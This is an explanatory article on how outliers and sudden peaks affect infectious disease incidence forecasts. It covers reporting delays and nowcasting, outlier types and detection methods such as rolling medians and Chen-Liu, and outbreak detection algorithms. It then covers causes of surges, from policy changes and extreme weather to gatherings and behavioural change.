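# Outliers and sudden peaks in epidemic forecasting: how they degrade forecasts of infection incidence, and the robust methods proposed

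## Incidence data and the models that forecast them

Epidemic forecasting uses the cases health authorities have already counted to estimate how many more they will count in the weeks ahead. Hospitals use the estimates to plan staff and beds, and public health agencies use them to time vaccination campaigns. Most forecasts are of incidence, the number of new cases or hospital admissions in a given period and place. According to *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (Lauer, Brown and Reich, 2020), research on the subject began in earnest in the 1990s and has grown quickly since 2005.

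Forecasts fail most often when incidence changes abruptly. An abrupt change also produces an outlier, an observation far from what the earlier data would suggest. Some outliers come from a surge, a real and rapid rise in infections. Others are reporting artefacts, jumps in the recorded count caused by how an agency counted or received its cases. The same number can have either origin because of how cases are recorded and reported.

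### From infection to published count

A woman who catches influenza on a Monday may feel well until Wednesday and wait until Friday to see a doctor, who takes a swab. A laboratory tests the swab after the weekend and sends the positive result to the health department, which records it in a database and publishes a total of the week's entries. *Nowcast-It*, a paper on software for adjusting recent counts, puts the usual delay between symptoms and report at several days for influenza, months for tuberculosis and sometimes years for AIDS.

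Many infections never reach the health system. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) cannot directly count infected people who have no symptoms, don't see a doctor, or test at home without reporting the result, according to its *Release Notes & Frequently Asked Questions*. A weekly incidence series therefore records contacts between sick people and the health system. It tracks infections only as long as the share of infections that reach the system stays roughly constant.

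Each recorded case also has at least two dates. The event date is when, for example, the patient first had symptoms, was swabbed or was admitted to hospital, and the report date is when the authorities learned of it. For norovirus in England, *An application of nowcasting methods* uses the specimen date as the event date because the national database doesn't record when symptoms began. New York City's health department had both the date of diagnosis and the date of first symptoms for most of its mpox patients in 2022, but it learned them on different days for 84% of 2,493 patients, according to *Nowcasting to Monitor Real-Time Mpox Trends During the 2022 Outbreak*.

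An agency that counts cases by event date always has incomplete figures for the latest weeks, because some cases have not yet been reported. The series therefore appears to fall at its end even when infections are steady. *Baseline nowcasting methods for handling delays in epidemiological data* (Johnson, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the correction. If 4 cases have been reported for the latest period, and past data suggest that 40% of cases are reported this early, the final count should be about 4 / 0.40 = 10. Forecasters call such an estimate of the present a nowcast, and its accuracy depends on reporting delays staying about the same.

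Counting by report date avoids the false decline but mixes cases from different weeks. If an office clears a backlog in one afternoon, the whole backlog is added to that week's total.

Later corrections can raise or lower the counts. In the COVID-19 data used in *A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023), removing duplicate records left some US states with a negative number of new cases on certain days. Lauer and colleagues note that counts also regularly dip during holidays and can rise at the end of a season, when staff prepare the final reports. None of these distortions reflects a change in the number of infections.

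Few offices report at weekends, so daily counts rise and fall with the working week. Most forecasters remove some of this noise by adding up the counts from Sunday to Saturday. US hospitals report influenza admissions for the same Sunday-to-Saturday week, and CDC's *HRD Protocol Final* sets the deadline at the following Tuesday. In the data of 11 November 2026, however, fewer than 80% of hospitals had reported completely for the latest week, both nationally and in more than half of the states, according to CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026).

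### Forecasts, hubs and the baseline

A point forecast gives a single number for a future week, while a probabilistic forecast gives a range of possible values and how likely each is. The horizon is the time between the last data and the target week, usually one to four weeks in this field. Probabilistic forecasts often take the form of prediction intervals, which are ranges that should contain the future value with a stated probability. About 95 of every hundred 95% intervals should contain the value later observed, and the share that do is the forecaster's coverage. In its forecast of 11 November 2026, CDC expected between 8,300 and 34,400 influenza admissions in the week ending 28 November, a range whose top is about four times its bottom.

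That forecast combined 46 models from 36 groups, which submit their predictions to a forecast hub. Kerr, Borchering and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse*, describe a hub as a central data portal that collects predictions in a common format, so that anyone can compare and combine them. CDC launched one of the earliest, the influenza challenge FluSight, in 2013. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub followed in April 2020, and nearly two dozen hubs now share one set of software standards. A complete weekly FluSight submission for the 2024–25 season covered 53 places, three horizons and 23 percentiles of the predicted distribution, as *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* reports, for a total of 3,657 numbers.

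Hubs judge the submissions against a baseline model, a deliberately simple forecast. Its central estimate for every future week is the latest observed value. To get the spread around that value, the baseline takes all past week-to-week changes, adds the mirror image of each (a rise of 20 also counts as a fall of 20), and cuts off anything below zero. *Evaluating the roles of weather and bird dynamics*, a study of West Nile virus forecasts, writes it as

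Yₜ₊ₕ = Yₜ + δₕ

where Yₜ is the latest count, h the horizon and δₕ a change drawn from that mirrored set. A model that cannot beat this has added nothing to the last published number.

An ensemble combines the forecasts of several models into one. FluSight's ensemble takes the median of the submitted values at each percentile, with every model counting equally. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared this ensemble with the baseline over three influenza seasons. For national admissions, the baseline's average error score was 36% to 78% higher than the median ensemble's, depending on the season. The paper also tested ensembles that gave more weight to models that had recently done well. In each season, some weighted versions beat the plain median, but no single version did so consistently.

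### How models turn past counts into a forecast

*Exponential smoothing* takes a weighted average of past counts, with weights that shrink exponentially as the counts get older. The forecaster keeps one number, the current level, and each week moves it a fixed fraction of the way towards the new count. The larger the fraction, the more closely the forecast follows the latest count. The Holt-Winters versions add a trend and a seasonal pattern.

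*ARIMA* (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a linear regression of the series on its own earlier values and the errors of earlier forecasts. "Integrated" means that the modeller may first replace the counts with their changes from one period to the next, which removes a steady drift. A seasonal version compares each value with the one a full cycle earlier. Banholzer and colleagues used daily data and compared each day with the same weekday of the previous week.

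*Mechanistic models* start from transmission. The oldest kind moves a population through compartments, from susceptible to infectious to recovered. Many short-term forecasts use a more compact form, the renewal equation:

Iₜ = Rₜ (w₁Iₜ₋₁ + w₂Iₜ₋₂ + w₃Iₜ₋₃ + …)

Iₜ is the expected number of new infections on day t. The weights w describe how infectious people are on each day after their own infection. Rₜ is the effective reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects under current conditions. Incidence grows when Rₜ is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. The forecaster estimates Rₜ from recent counts, assumes how it will develop, and runs the equation forward. EpiEstim, a widely used program, estimates Rₜ over a window of recent days, and a longer window gives a smoother estimate. EpiNow2 also accounts for the delays between infection and report.

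Banholzer and colleagues found that statistical models such as ARIMA were on average at least as accurate as mechanistic models, which use knowledge of transmission, when forecasting one and two weeks ahead in six US states during the first year of COVID-19. Mechanistic models still have one advantage that matters for sudden peaks because, as Lauer and colleagues point out, they can produce a course of events that has no precedent in the data, whereas statistical models usually stay within patterns already observed.

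*Recurrent and transformer networks* are neural networks, functions with many adjustable parameters that modellers fit by reducing the errors on training examples. A recurrent network processes the series one week at a time and carries internal values forward from each week to the next. A transformer processes a stretch of weeks together and uses an operation called attention to compute how much weight to give each week relative to the others.

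Modellers also fit neural networks to different data than the older methods. Using *IDOBE*, a collection of more than 10,000 past outbreaks of 13 diseases, Adiga, Chou and colleagues (2026) fitted ARIMA and exponential smoothing afresh to each outbreak as it unfolded. But they trained the networks on 60% of the outbreaks, tuned them on another 20%, and tested them on outbreaks in neither group. Exponential smoothing did best before the peak, and a transformer did best after it. Simpler networks without recurrence or attention performed well in both phases. Because the collection treats each wave as a separate outbreak, the test does not cover the transition from one wave to the next.

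*Time-series foundation models* are large networks trained in advance on many series, often from different fields, and then applied to a new series with little or no further training. They are attractive for epidemiology because disease records are short. Among the 40 datasets that Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) assembled for *EpiCastBench*, one on tuberculosis in China has only 60 monthly observations.

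Chronos, a well-known example, rescales the counts, rounds each to one of a fixed set of values, and predicts the next value much as a language model predicts the next word. Jafari, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Key Features of Time Series Foundation Models from Epidemic Forecasting*, worry that this rounding can blur the height and slope of an epidemic curve. In their tests on US influenza, pretraining helped most at horizons of three and four weeks, and helped more when the training data came from a related process such as influenza hospitalisations. Their own model, which combines several pretrained forecasters, did best overall.

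### Two series that agree until week 11

All of these models take the published count as input, including any errors in it. Two hypothetical series illustrate the effect. Both stay at 100 cases a week for ten weeks, then jump to 400 in week 11.

| Week | 1–10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 100 each | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Series B | 100 each | 400 | 800 | 400 | 100 |

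In series A, the 400 consists of 100 ordinary cases and 300 late reports that a health department entered all at once. In series B, an epidemic has begun. At the end of week 11, the forecaster has the same eleven numbers for both series.

The baseline model forecasts 400 for week 12, which is 300 too high for series A and 400 too low for series B. Its spread helps little. The baseline uses the ten weekly changes so far, nine zeros and one rise of 300, together with their negatives. Eighteen of these twenty values are zero, so it gives a 90% chance to exactly 400 and 5% each to 100 and 700. (Real counts fluctuate from week to week, which would smooth this distribution.) Averaging doesn't solve the problem either. A forecaster who thinks the two explanations equally likely and publishes the mean of 100 and 800 forecasts 450, which is far from both outcomes. Lauer and colleagues warn that this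 kind of point forecast can suggest a medium-sized outbreak when the likely futures are a small one and a large one.

Any method that uses only these eleven counts, however elaborate, must return the same forecast for both series. If it discounts the 400, it will do well on series A but miss the first week of the epidemic in series B. If it follows the 400 upwards, it will forecast a nonexistent epidemic in series A. A probabilistic forecast can give some weight to both futures, but the counts alone are not enough to determine how much weight each deserves.

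The event dates could distinguish the two series. The 300 late reports in series A belong to earlier weeks, and if they were spread evenly over the first ten weeks, the true count in each of those weeks was 130. Plotted by event date, series A would have no peak, while the new cases in series B would still cluster around week 11.

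## Telling reporting errors from real surges

A forecaster without event dates can still look at the shape of a disturbance. A backlog raises one week's count but not the next week's, while an outbreak usually affects several weeks. Fox (1972) distinguished two such shapes, additive and innovational outliers. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, credits that paper with first raising the issue. Chen and Liu (1993), in *Joint Estimation of Model Parameters and Outlier Effects in Time Series*, work with four types of outlier.

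### Four shapes of outlier

Each type adds an effect to the count that would otherwise have appeared:

Zₜ = Yₜ + ω cₖ

Zₜ is the published count in week t, Yₜ the count without the disturbance, ω the size of the initial jump, and k the number of weeks since the jump. The types differ only in cₖ, the share of the jump that remains after k weeks.

An *additive outlier* affects only one period, so c is 1 in the week of the event and 0 afterwards. A backlog entered in one afternoon produces this pattern. *Detection and Estimation of Structural Changes and Outliers in Unobserved Components* (Kaiser, 1998) gives a recording error as an example.

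A *level shift* is permanent, so c stays at 1. If a health department starts to count positive home tests as cases, every later weekly count will be higher than under the old definition.

A *temporary change* fades at a fixed rate, with cₖ = δᵏ. Chen and Liu recommend δ = 0.7, which leaves 70% of the effect after one week and 49% after two. A holiday dip fits this pattern with a negative ω if reporting recovers gradually. If offices then enter the missed cases all at once, the count rebounds above its normal level, and the analyst has to add a positive outlier for the rebound.

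An *innovational outlier* is a shock that affects later values through the series' ordinary dynamics. Suppose 300 people catch an infection at a wedding and pass it on. The later cases arise in the same way as any others, so cₖ depends on how strongly each week's count normally influences the following ones.

The table shows a series that would otherwise stay at 100 but jumps by 300 in week 11. In the simple ARIMA model used here, the expected count is 50 plus half the previous week's count.

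| Type | Effect after k weeks | Week 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier | 300, then 0 | 100 | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Innovational outlier | 300 × 0.5ᵏ | 100 | 400 | 250 | 175 | 138 |
| Temporary change | 300 × 0.7ᵏ | 100 | 400 | 310 | 247 | 203 |
| Level shift | 300 | 100 | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The innovational outlier fades here because the model pulls the series back towards 100. Chen and Liu note that in some models without this pull, the same shock permanently shifts the level of the series.

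A real disease series can contain several types of outlier. The R Project distributes four-weekly counts from northern Quebec, starting in January 1990, of infections with *Campylobacter*, a common cause of gastroenteritis. A replication by the University of Hohenheim includes two outliers that the statisticians Fokianos and Fried had identified earlier, a level shift from the 84th count onwards and a huge spike at the 100th.

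The shape of an outlier doesn't establish its cause. A contaminated meal can make 300 people ill in one week without leading to later infections, which produces an additive outlier made up entirely of real cases. Even the statistical type of an outlier is partly a matter of choice. Agostinelli (2026), in *Comments on "Challenges of cellwise outliers"*, points out that several different outlier processes can always generate the same contaminated series. He recommends a description that uses few outliers.

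### How the detection methods work

The simplest methods compare each count with its neighbours. Epiprocess, a software package from the Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a rolling median (source file *R/outliers.R*). For each day, it takes the median count over 21 days, from ten days before to ten days after. It then subtracts these medians from the counts and calculates the interquartile range of the differences, which is the width of their middle half. By default, it flags any count more than twice this range from its median.

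The median is useful because an outlier distorts the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose nine weekly counts are 96, 104, 99, 101, 400, 98, 103, 97 and 102. Their mean is 133 and their standard deviation is 100, so the 400 lies 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, and a test that flags values more than three standard deviations away misses it. The test would also miss a count of 4,000 in its place, because no value in a set of nine can lie more than 2.67 standard deviations from the mean. The median of the nine counts is 101 and their interquartile range is 5. A test that allows counts within twice that range of the median accepts 91 to 111 and flags the 400.

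Daily counts need a further step because they vary with the working week. *Seasonal-trend decomposition* splits a series into a smooth trend, a repeating pattern and a remainder. The program applies its interquartile rule to the remainder, so it does not flag a low Sunday count if Sundays are always low.

CMU Delphi's *Detect and correct outliers in signals* applies a rolling median and two decompositions, one with a weekly pattern and one without, to a year of daily COVID-19 counts from Florida and New Jersey. A majority vote of the three methods flags 22 of the 730 values. One is New Jersey's count of −8 on 19 July 2020, an obvious error. Another is Florida's 15,300 on 12 July, which the program replaces with a suggested value of 10,181. This is still about fifteen times Florida's count on 1 June, so the correction lowered only the top of the peak and kept most of the summer rise. The methods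 cannot show whether the roughly 5,000 cases removed were old or new.

Chen and Liu start from an ARIMA model and examine its errors, each count minus the forecast made the week before. In the example above, the forecast for week 12 is 50 plus half of 400, or 250. The count that week is 100 after an additive outlier, an error of −150, and 400 after a level shift, an error of +150. Each type of outlier therefore produces a different sequence of errors. The last row of the next table applies the same model to series B, the hypothetical epidemic with counts of 400, 800, 400 and 100.

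| Type | Error in week 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive outlier (series A) | +300 | −150 | 0 | 0 |
| Innovational outlier | +300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporary change | +300 | +60 | +42 | +29 |
| Level shift | +300 | +150 | +150 | +150 |
| Series B | +300 | +550 | −50 | −150 |

Their procedure has three stages:

1. The program fits the model and computes its errors. For every week and every type, it estimates the size of the outlier that would best explain the errors and divides this by its standard error. If the largest ratio exceeds a chosen limit, it records that outlier, subtracts the effect and searches again. When it finds no more, it refits the model to the adjusted series and repeats the search.
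2. It estimates the sizes of all recorded outliers together and drops those whose ratio now falls below the limit. It then refits the model, and continues until the estimates settle.
3. It goes back to the original series and repeats the detection with the improved model.

A lower limit catches more outliers but also produces more false flags. Chen and Liu simulated series of 100 values, with one outlier per series. In one model, a limit of 3.0 correctly identified 64% of additive outliers three times the size of the ordinary noise, with an average of 0.3 false flags per series. Lowering the limit to 2.25 raised the share to 89% and the average to 4.2 false flags. With the limit at 3.0, the procedure correctly identified only 22% of level shifts of the same size. López-de-Lacalle's *Detection of Outliers in Time Series*, a software version of the procedure, uses a stricter default of 3.5.

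These simulations assume normally distributed noise. When Chen and Liu tried skewed noise, the procedure found the extreme values but could not separate outliers from ordinary large observations. This matters for disease data because small counts are usually skewed. *Intervention analysis for integer-valued autoregressive models* (2023) uses a model designed for counts and obtains its limits by simulation. The analyst fits the model as if the series had no outliers, generates many artificial series from it, and checks whether the largest test statistic in the real series is unusual compared with the largest in each artificial series.

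### Masking and swamping

Several outliers can keep one another from being detected, which statisticians call *masking*. Suppose the 103 and the 104 among the nine counts above had also been 400. The median would still be 101, but the interquartile range would grow from 5 to 302 and the upper limit from 111 to 705. The rule would then flag none of the three. It can miss both a surge and a backlog that an office clears over several weeks for this reason.

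*Swamping* is the opposite mistake, in which outliers make ordinary values look extreme. Week 12 of series A has a normal count of 100, but the model forecast 250 because the previous count was 400. A program that checks only the size of the errors may flag both weeks.

Chen and Liu reduce both problems by estimating neighbouring outliers together, but the result also depends on which types of outlier the analyst allows. Their example is monthly sales of American variety stores, which dropped to a lower level in 1976. When they allowed only additive and innovational outliers, the procedure found six, including three in consecutive months at the time of the drop. When they allowed all four types, it found three, and a single level shift accounted for the drop. An analyst who doesn't allow level shifts when modelling a disease series could likewise mistake one change of case definition for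 several weeks of separate outliers.

### Why the latest week is the hardest

All the errors for week 11 in the table are +300. Chen and Liu show that, in their models, the estimated size of an outlier at the last observation always equals the last error, whichever type the analyst assumes. The data therefore contain no information about the type until another count arrives. Their published detection rates are for an easier case, in which the outlier is the 40th of 100 observations and the 60 later values help classify it.

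The rolling median has a related weakness on the latest day, when the ten following days don't exist yet and the program has only the earlier half of its window. In a growing epidemic, the median then reflects the level of about five days earlier, so the latest count lies above it even if growth is smooth. The Florida example avoids this problem because it uses data retrieved in May 2022, almost two years after the peak. Programs that remove seasonal patterns also treat the ends of a series differently from the middle, and *Linearisation with the TRAMO and RegARIMA models* explains that their estimates for the most recent observations are subject to revision.

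Series A and series B can be told apart in week 12. The count of 100 in series A gives an error of −150, exactly what an additive outlier would produce. The count of 800 in series B gives an error of +550, which fits none of the four outlier types, because in this model none of their effects grows after the first week. The procedure might record weeks 11 and 12 of series B as two separate outliers, although both are part of the same epidemic.

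If the forecaster waits the extra week, incidence in series B has doubled by the time they can recognise the surge. The extra week may also be inconclusive, because if the agency counts by event date, a low first figure for week 12 may only reflect late reports.

Chen and Liu (1993), in *Forecasting time series with outliers*, propose using a lower threshold for detecting outliers near the end of the series, so that a disturbance there is at least flagged. They acknowledge that statistical procedures may still fail to determine its type, and see this as a reason to combine forecasts with human judgement.

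### Evidence from outside the series

The quickest answer often comes from the reporting agency. If the agency publishes the week 11 count with a note that 300 of the 400 cases are late entries, forecasters have the answer that same week. They can then add this information to the model. JDemetra+'s *User-defined outliers*, a guide to seasonal adjustment software, describes how a user can enter the date and type of a known event instead of leaving both to automatic detection.

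Dates of first symptoms would also separate the two series, but they are often missing or late. Test positivity, the share of tests that are positive, may be available sooner. In a region that normally finds 100 cases in 1,000 tests, a laboratory backlog of 3,000 results with 300 positives would raise the total to 400 cases in 4,000 tests and leave positivity at 10%. An epidemic week in which 400 of 2,000 people tested positive would also produce 400 cases, but positivity would double to 20%. The comparison fails if the laboratory reports negative results on time and positive ones late, because the backlog then raises positivity too.

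Wastewater measurements don't depend on who takes a test or when an office enters the result. Infected people shed some viruses into the sewers, so a real surge should raise the concentration there, while a reporting backlog has no effect on it. But single samples are noisy, and heavy rain can dilute them. Comparing neighbouring regions can also help, since a surge often crosses borders. But a local outbreak may not have spread yet, and two regions that share a laboratory may have the same backlog.

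The size of the area studied affects which outliers an analyst can detect. Weisent, Seaver and colleagues (2014), in *The importance of climatic factors and outliers*, examined ten years of monthly *Campylobacter* infections in the US state of Georgia. They looked for errors of more than three standard deviations from a seasonal ARIMA model and also compared each month with its usual level. They found no outliers in the statewide series but one or two in each of the state's nine climate divisions. They checked these outliers for links to known outbreaks, but caution that outbreak reporting may have been inconsistent over the period.

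None of these sources is reliable enough to use alone. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) found that US COVID-19 case forecasts did worst when reported cases changed rapidly, and advised decision makers to consult a broad set of indicators.

### When the outlier is the signal

Public health agencies also search for outliers to find outbreaks. Paddy Farrington and colleagues published one of the most widely used methods in 1996, for infection reports in England and Wales. It estimates the normal count for the current week from counts at the same time of year in earlier years, typically seven weeks from each of the past five years. If the current count exceeds an upper limit around that estimate, the method raises an alarm.

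Past outbreaks would raise the estimated normal level and mask new outbreaks. The algorithm therefore fits its model once, measures how far each past week lies above the fitted level, and fits the model again with less weight on the high weeks. If s is a week's distance above the fitted level in units of ordinary variation, any week with s above 1 receives a weight proportional to 1/s². A past outbreak week with s = 4 has one-sixteenth the weight of an ordinary week.

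In 2013 Noufaily, Farrington and colleagues revised the method because it produced too many false alarms. A cut-off of 1 also reduces the weight of many weeks that are high only by chance, which makes the estimate of the normal level too low. The revision raises the cut-off to 2.58 and uses data from the whole year. It also leaves out the latest 26 weeks, so that an outbreak already under way doesn't raise the normal level it is compared with. The outbreak detection tool of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) includes default settings for this version, according to R-universe's *EpiSignalDetection*.

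Because the method needs only past data, it can assess week 11 as soon as the count arrives. If 100 cases a week had also been normal in earlier years, it would raise an alarm for both series A and series B. Dias cautions in *EpiReport Vignette*, an ECDC document, that such signals "do not necessarily correspond to outbreaks", and epidemiologists have to investigate them. Forecasters who clean their data automatically may skip that step. In its guidance on malaria data, Ahadi Analytics warns that an analyst may "correct" a real outbreak by mistake, and asks for a manual investigation to tell data errors from real outbreaks.

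## What causes sudden peaks in incidence

In the renewal equation, new infections depend on the number of recent infections and on the effective reproduction number, Rₜ. A surge that is not a reporting error therefore begins either with many people infected at once, as at a wedding, or with a rise in Rₜ. Rₜ rises when people meet more often, when the pathogen spreads more easily, or when fewer people are immune.

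Even a modest change in Rₜ has a large effect because it compounds. Suppose each infection leads to the next after five days and Rₜ is 0.95. After six weeks, incidence will have fallen to 65% of its starting level. If transmission rises by 20% at the start, Rₜ becomes 1.14, and incidence after six weeks will be three times its starting level. A forecast that assumes Rₜ is still 0.95 will be too low by a factor of 4.6.

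### Policy changes

A lockdown reduces contacts on the day it begins, but reported incidence follows its earlier trend for a week or more before changing, because infections are reported with a delay. For the same reason, the effect of lifting a lockdown also appears late in the reports.

A change in testing can produce a level shift instead of a peak. Vaccination usually changes the trend gradually, because a campaign takes months to reach everyone and protection takes time to develop. In *Forecasting local hospital bed demand for COVID-19 using on-request simulations*, Kociurzynski, D'Ambrosio and colleagues (2023) model hospital demand in Germany and assume that protection takes about two weeks to develop after each of the first two doses.

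Houdroge, Palmer and colleagues (2023), in *Frequent and unpredictable changes in COVID-19 policies and restrictions reduce the accuracy*, examined how much policy changes had affected their own projections. The developers of the Janssen COVID-19 vaccine needed trial sites where many people were likely to catch the disease, so between June and August 2020 the team projected cases in 72 cities and regions in ten countries for 15 September to 31 October. They used the Covasim model, which simulates individual people and their contacts at home, at school, at work and in the community.

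Each place had five scenarios because future government policy was unknown. In one, restrictions stayed the same. In the other four, transmission rose by 10% or 20%, either six or ten weeks after the data ended. Where cases were already rising again, the scenarios involved tighter restrictions instead.

The recorded cases fell within the range of the scenarios in 27 places and outside it in 45. In 78% of those 45, the projection was too low. For Paris, the model projected that 0.41% to 0.52% of the population would test positive over 30 days, but 3.70% did, seven times the upper limit. New York's recorded cases fell within the projected range, but that range ran from almost no cases to more than three times the actual number.

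The team then tested 17 possible explanations, including poverty, temperature and how well the model had fitted earlier data. In the final analysis, the only statistically significant result was that the projections did better where restrictions had changed in the assumed direction and within a month of the assumed date.

| Assumption about policy | Cases within range | Cases outside range | Share within range |
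|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 places | 26 places | 49% |
| Incorrect | 2 places | 19 places | 10% |

After adjustment for other factors, a correct assumption multiplied the odds of success by 15. The 95% confidence interval is 2 to 209, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The result also follows partly from how the comparison was set up. As Houdroge and colleagues point out, a projection isn't really wrong if its scenario never happened.

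The 49% is more informative because it means about half of the projections failed even when the policy assumption was right. The team suggests that people may have changed their behaviour in ways the model did not include, or that restrictions had a different effect than expected. The method also made the ranges too narrow, because their limits were the lowest and highest of the five scenarios' medians, which leaves out the random variation within each scenario. Finally, the model assumed a constant testing rate, but actual testing stayed within 25% of that rate in only 14 of the 72 places.

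Policy changes also disrupt forecasts over much shorter periods. In *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues (2022) forecast the number of infections in Dutch municipalities one week ahead for the second half of 2020. The forecasts were accurate only during longer periods without changes in restrictions. Accuracy fell in the first week after a change and recovered in the second. They attribute the drop mainly to missing information about the people infected most recently.

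Forecasters may misjudge the effect of a new rule even when they know its date. The Dutch team estimated from case data that contacts fell after a partial lockdown in autumn 2020, but that local contacts rose when the government added further restrictions in November.

China abruptly ended its zero-COVID policy in December 2022, and a large wave of COVID-19 followed. The policy change also disrupted the records of other diseases. Qin, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Collateral effects of COVID-19 countermeasures on hepatitis E incidence pattern*, studied monthly cases of hepatitis E, a liver infection that spreads mainly through contaminated food and water. They fitted a seasonal ARIMA model, a Holt-Winters model and a small neural network to pre-pandemic data. The table gives the range of average percentage errors across the three models.

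| Period | Average error |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 5% |
| January to May 2020 | 75–84% |
| June 2020 to February 2021 | 20–30% |
| March 2021 to November 2022 | 7–9% |
| December 2022 to January 2023 | 75–97% |
| February 2023 | 3–12% |

The large errors came from a fall in recorded cases. In the winter of 2022–23, the forecasts were almost twice the recorded numbers. Qin and colleagues attribute the deviations to COVID-19 countermeasures, which is plausible for early 2020 but less so for winter 2022–23, when China was lifting them. Hepatitis E also takes several weeks to cause symptoms, so a drop in infections would not normally appear and vanish within two months. More likely, fewer patients sought or received a diagnosis while hospitals were full of COVID-19 patients, although the case counts alone cannot confirm this.

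### Floods, droughts and heat

Extreme weather affects infections through several intermediate steps. Heavy rain leaves pools of water in which mosquitoes breed. Floods and cyclones can contaminate drinking water and force people into crowded shelters. In a drought, people store water at home, often in open containers where the mosquitoes that carry dengue lay their eggs. Warmth makes the mosquitoes develop faster and the virus multiply faster inside them. Each step takes time, so incidence may start to rise only weeks or months after the event.

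Lowe, Lee and colleagues (2021) measured these delays in *Combined effects of hydrometeorological hazards and urbanisation on dengue risk in Brazil*, using almost 12.9 million dengue cases reported between 2001 and 2019. They divided Brazil into 558 areas and compared each area's monthly cases with a drought index that runs from −10 (very dry) to 10 (very wet). Their model estimated how conditions in one month changed the risk of dengue in that month and in each of the next six. It also allowed for temperature, the season and differences between areas and years.

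| Area | Highest relative risk after extreme wetness | Delay | Highest relative risk after drought | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Brazil | 1.56 | 1 month | 1.43 | 4 months |
| Highly urban | 1.58 | 2 months | 1.60 | 4 months |
| More rural | 1.77 | none | 1.15 | 4 months |

A relative risk of 1.56 means 56% more dengue than under normal conditions. The contrast between urban and rural areas is clear after drought, but for wet conditions their confidence intervals overlap widely. These figures are also averages over many events, and an increase of about half is much smaller than the jumps in a major epidemic. The weather therefore makes a surge more likely but doesn't determine its size.

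Lowe and colleagues attribute the effect of drought to household water storage. In support, they found a higher risk after drought in areas with frequent water shortages. But they had no data on mosquitoes, so they could not test whether mosquitoes linked the stored water to the infections.

The delay is useful to forecasters because rainfall records already show a drought that will raise dengue risk in four months, while past dengue counts contain no sign of it.

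The floods that hit Pakistan in June 2022 led to a large increase in malaria. According to the World Health Organization's outbreak notice *Malaria* (2022), Sindh province confirmed 69,123 cases in August 2022, compared with 19,826 in August 2021. In Balochistan, the number almost doubled, from 22,032 to 41,368. Comparing the same month in both years removes the usual effect of the season.

Test positivity suggests that more testing was not the only cause of the rise. In Balochistan, positivity increased from 14.1% in July to 30.7% in September, according to WHO's *Pakistan floods situation report 3* (2022). Part of that increase may be seasonal, since malaria commonly rises after the monsoon. The floods also damaged about 1,500 health facilities, so the counts probably missed some patients. A disaster can raise infections while weakening reporting, which makes the recorded peak too low.

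Two estimates of malaria cases across Pakistan differ widely, but both show a large surge in 2022. WHO's annual figures rose about fivefold, from 500,000 cases in 2021 to about 2.6 million in 2022, according to CIDRAP's *Climate change, other pressures erode malaria progress, WHO says* (2023). *Mapping the global prevalence, incidence, and mortality of Plasmodium falciparum* estimates that cases of *Plasmodium vivax* alone, the most common malaria parasite in Pakistan, rose about threefold over the same period, from 1.91 million to 5.81 million.

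Other floods have had different effects. The systematic review *Impact of flooding events on waterborne and vector-borne infections* includes a study of a 2020 flood in Uganda. Malaria risk was 2.4 times its normal level in the first month after the flood, 7.6 times in the second and 5.6 times in the third. Another study in the review found that malaria in Kenya tended to be lower when floods occurred. One possible reason is that fast-moving water can wash mosquito larvae away.

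### Gatherings, funerals and caution

Many people can catch an infection at a gathering on the same day. They then fall ill within one incubation period, which produces a steep but narrow peak, and any people they infect form a second wave. The event does not affect case counts until the first guests fall ill.

A single funeral in Guinea led to 85 new cases during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa (Hayashi and Eisenberg, 2017, *Changing Burial Practices Explain Temporal Trends in the 2014 Ebola Outbreak*). Families traditionally washed, touched and kissed the body, and the virus can survive in a body for up to seven days. Health workers promoted safer burials, which many families at first considered an insult to the dead.

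Behaviour can also end a surge. As cases rise, people may become more cautious, which lowers Rₜ and prevents the peak that a model would predict from earlier growth. Ward, Deardon and Deeth (2023), in *A Framework for Incorporating Behavioural Change into Individual-Level Spatial Epidemic Models*, describe this with an "alarm function". One version is

aₜ = 1 − exp(−δ Iₜ₋₁)

Iₜ₋₁ is the number of people infectious in the previous period, and δ determines how strongly the population reacts. The alarm aₜ is 0 when nobody is infectious and approaches 1 as infections increase. One model multiplies people's susceptibility by 1 − aₜ. Another version of the alarm switches on at a fixed number of infections, which suits situations where a government imposes rules when cases pass a threshold.

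The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical epidemic in which cases would double every week if nobody changed their behaviour. In the second row, δ is 0.001 and the alarm reduces each week's growth.

| Week | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant behaviour | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Growing caution | 100 | 181 | 302 | 447 | 571 | 645 |

Incidence in the cautious population levels off at about 690 cases a week, even without new rules or a shortage of people to infect. In week 1, the two rows differ by only 10%, which is less than the usual noise in many disease series. A forecaster who fits a constant growth rate to the first few weeks will therefore forecast a peak that does not occur. If people relax once cases fall, a second peak can follow.

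Hayashi and Eisenberg looked for such a change in the Ebola data. In their model, people choose between traditional and safe burials and tend to copy others who seem better off. Traditional burials become less attractive as infections increase, while safe burials carry a fixed social penalty. They fitted this model to cases and deaths in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone and compared it with a version in which burial practices never changed.

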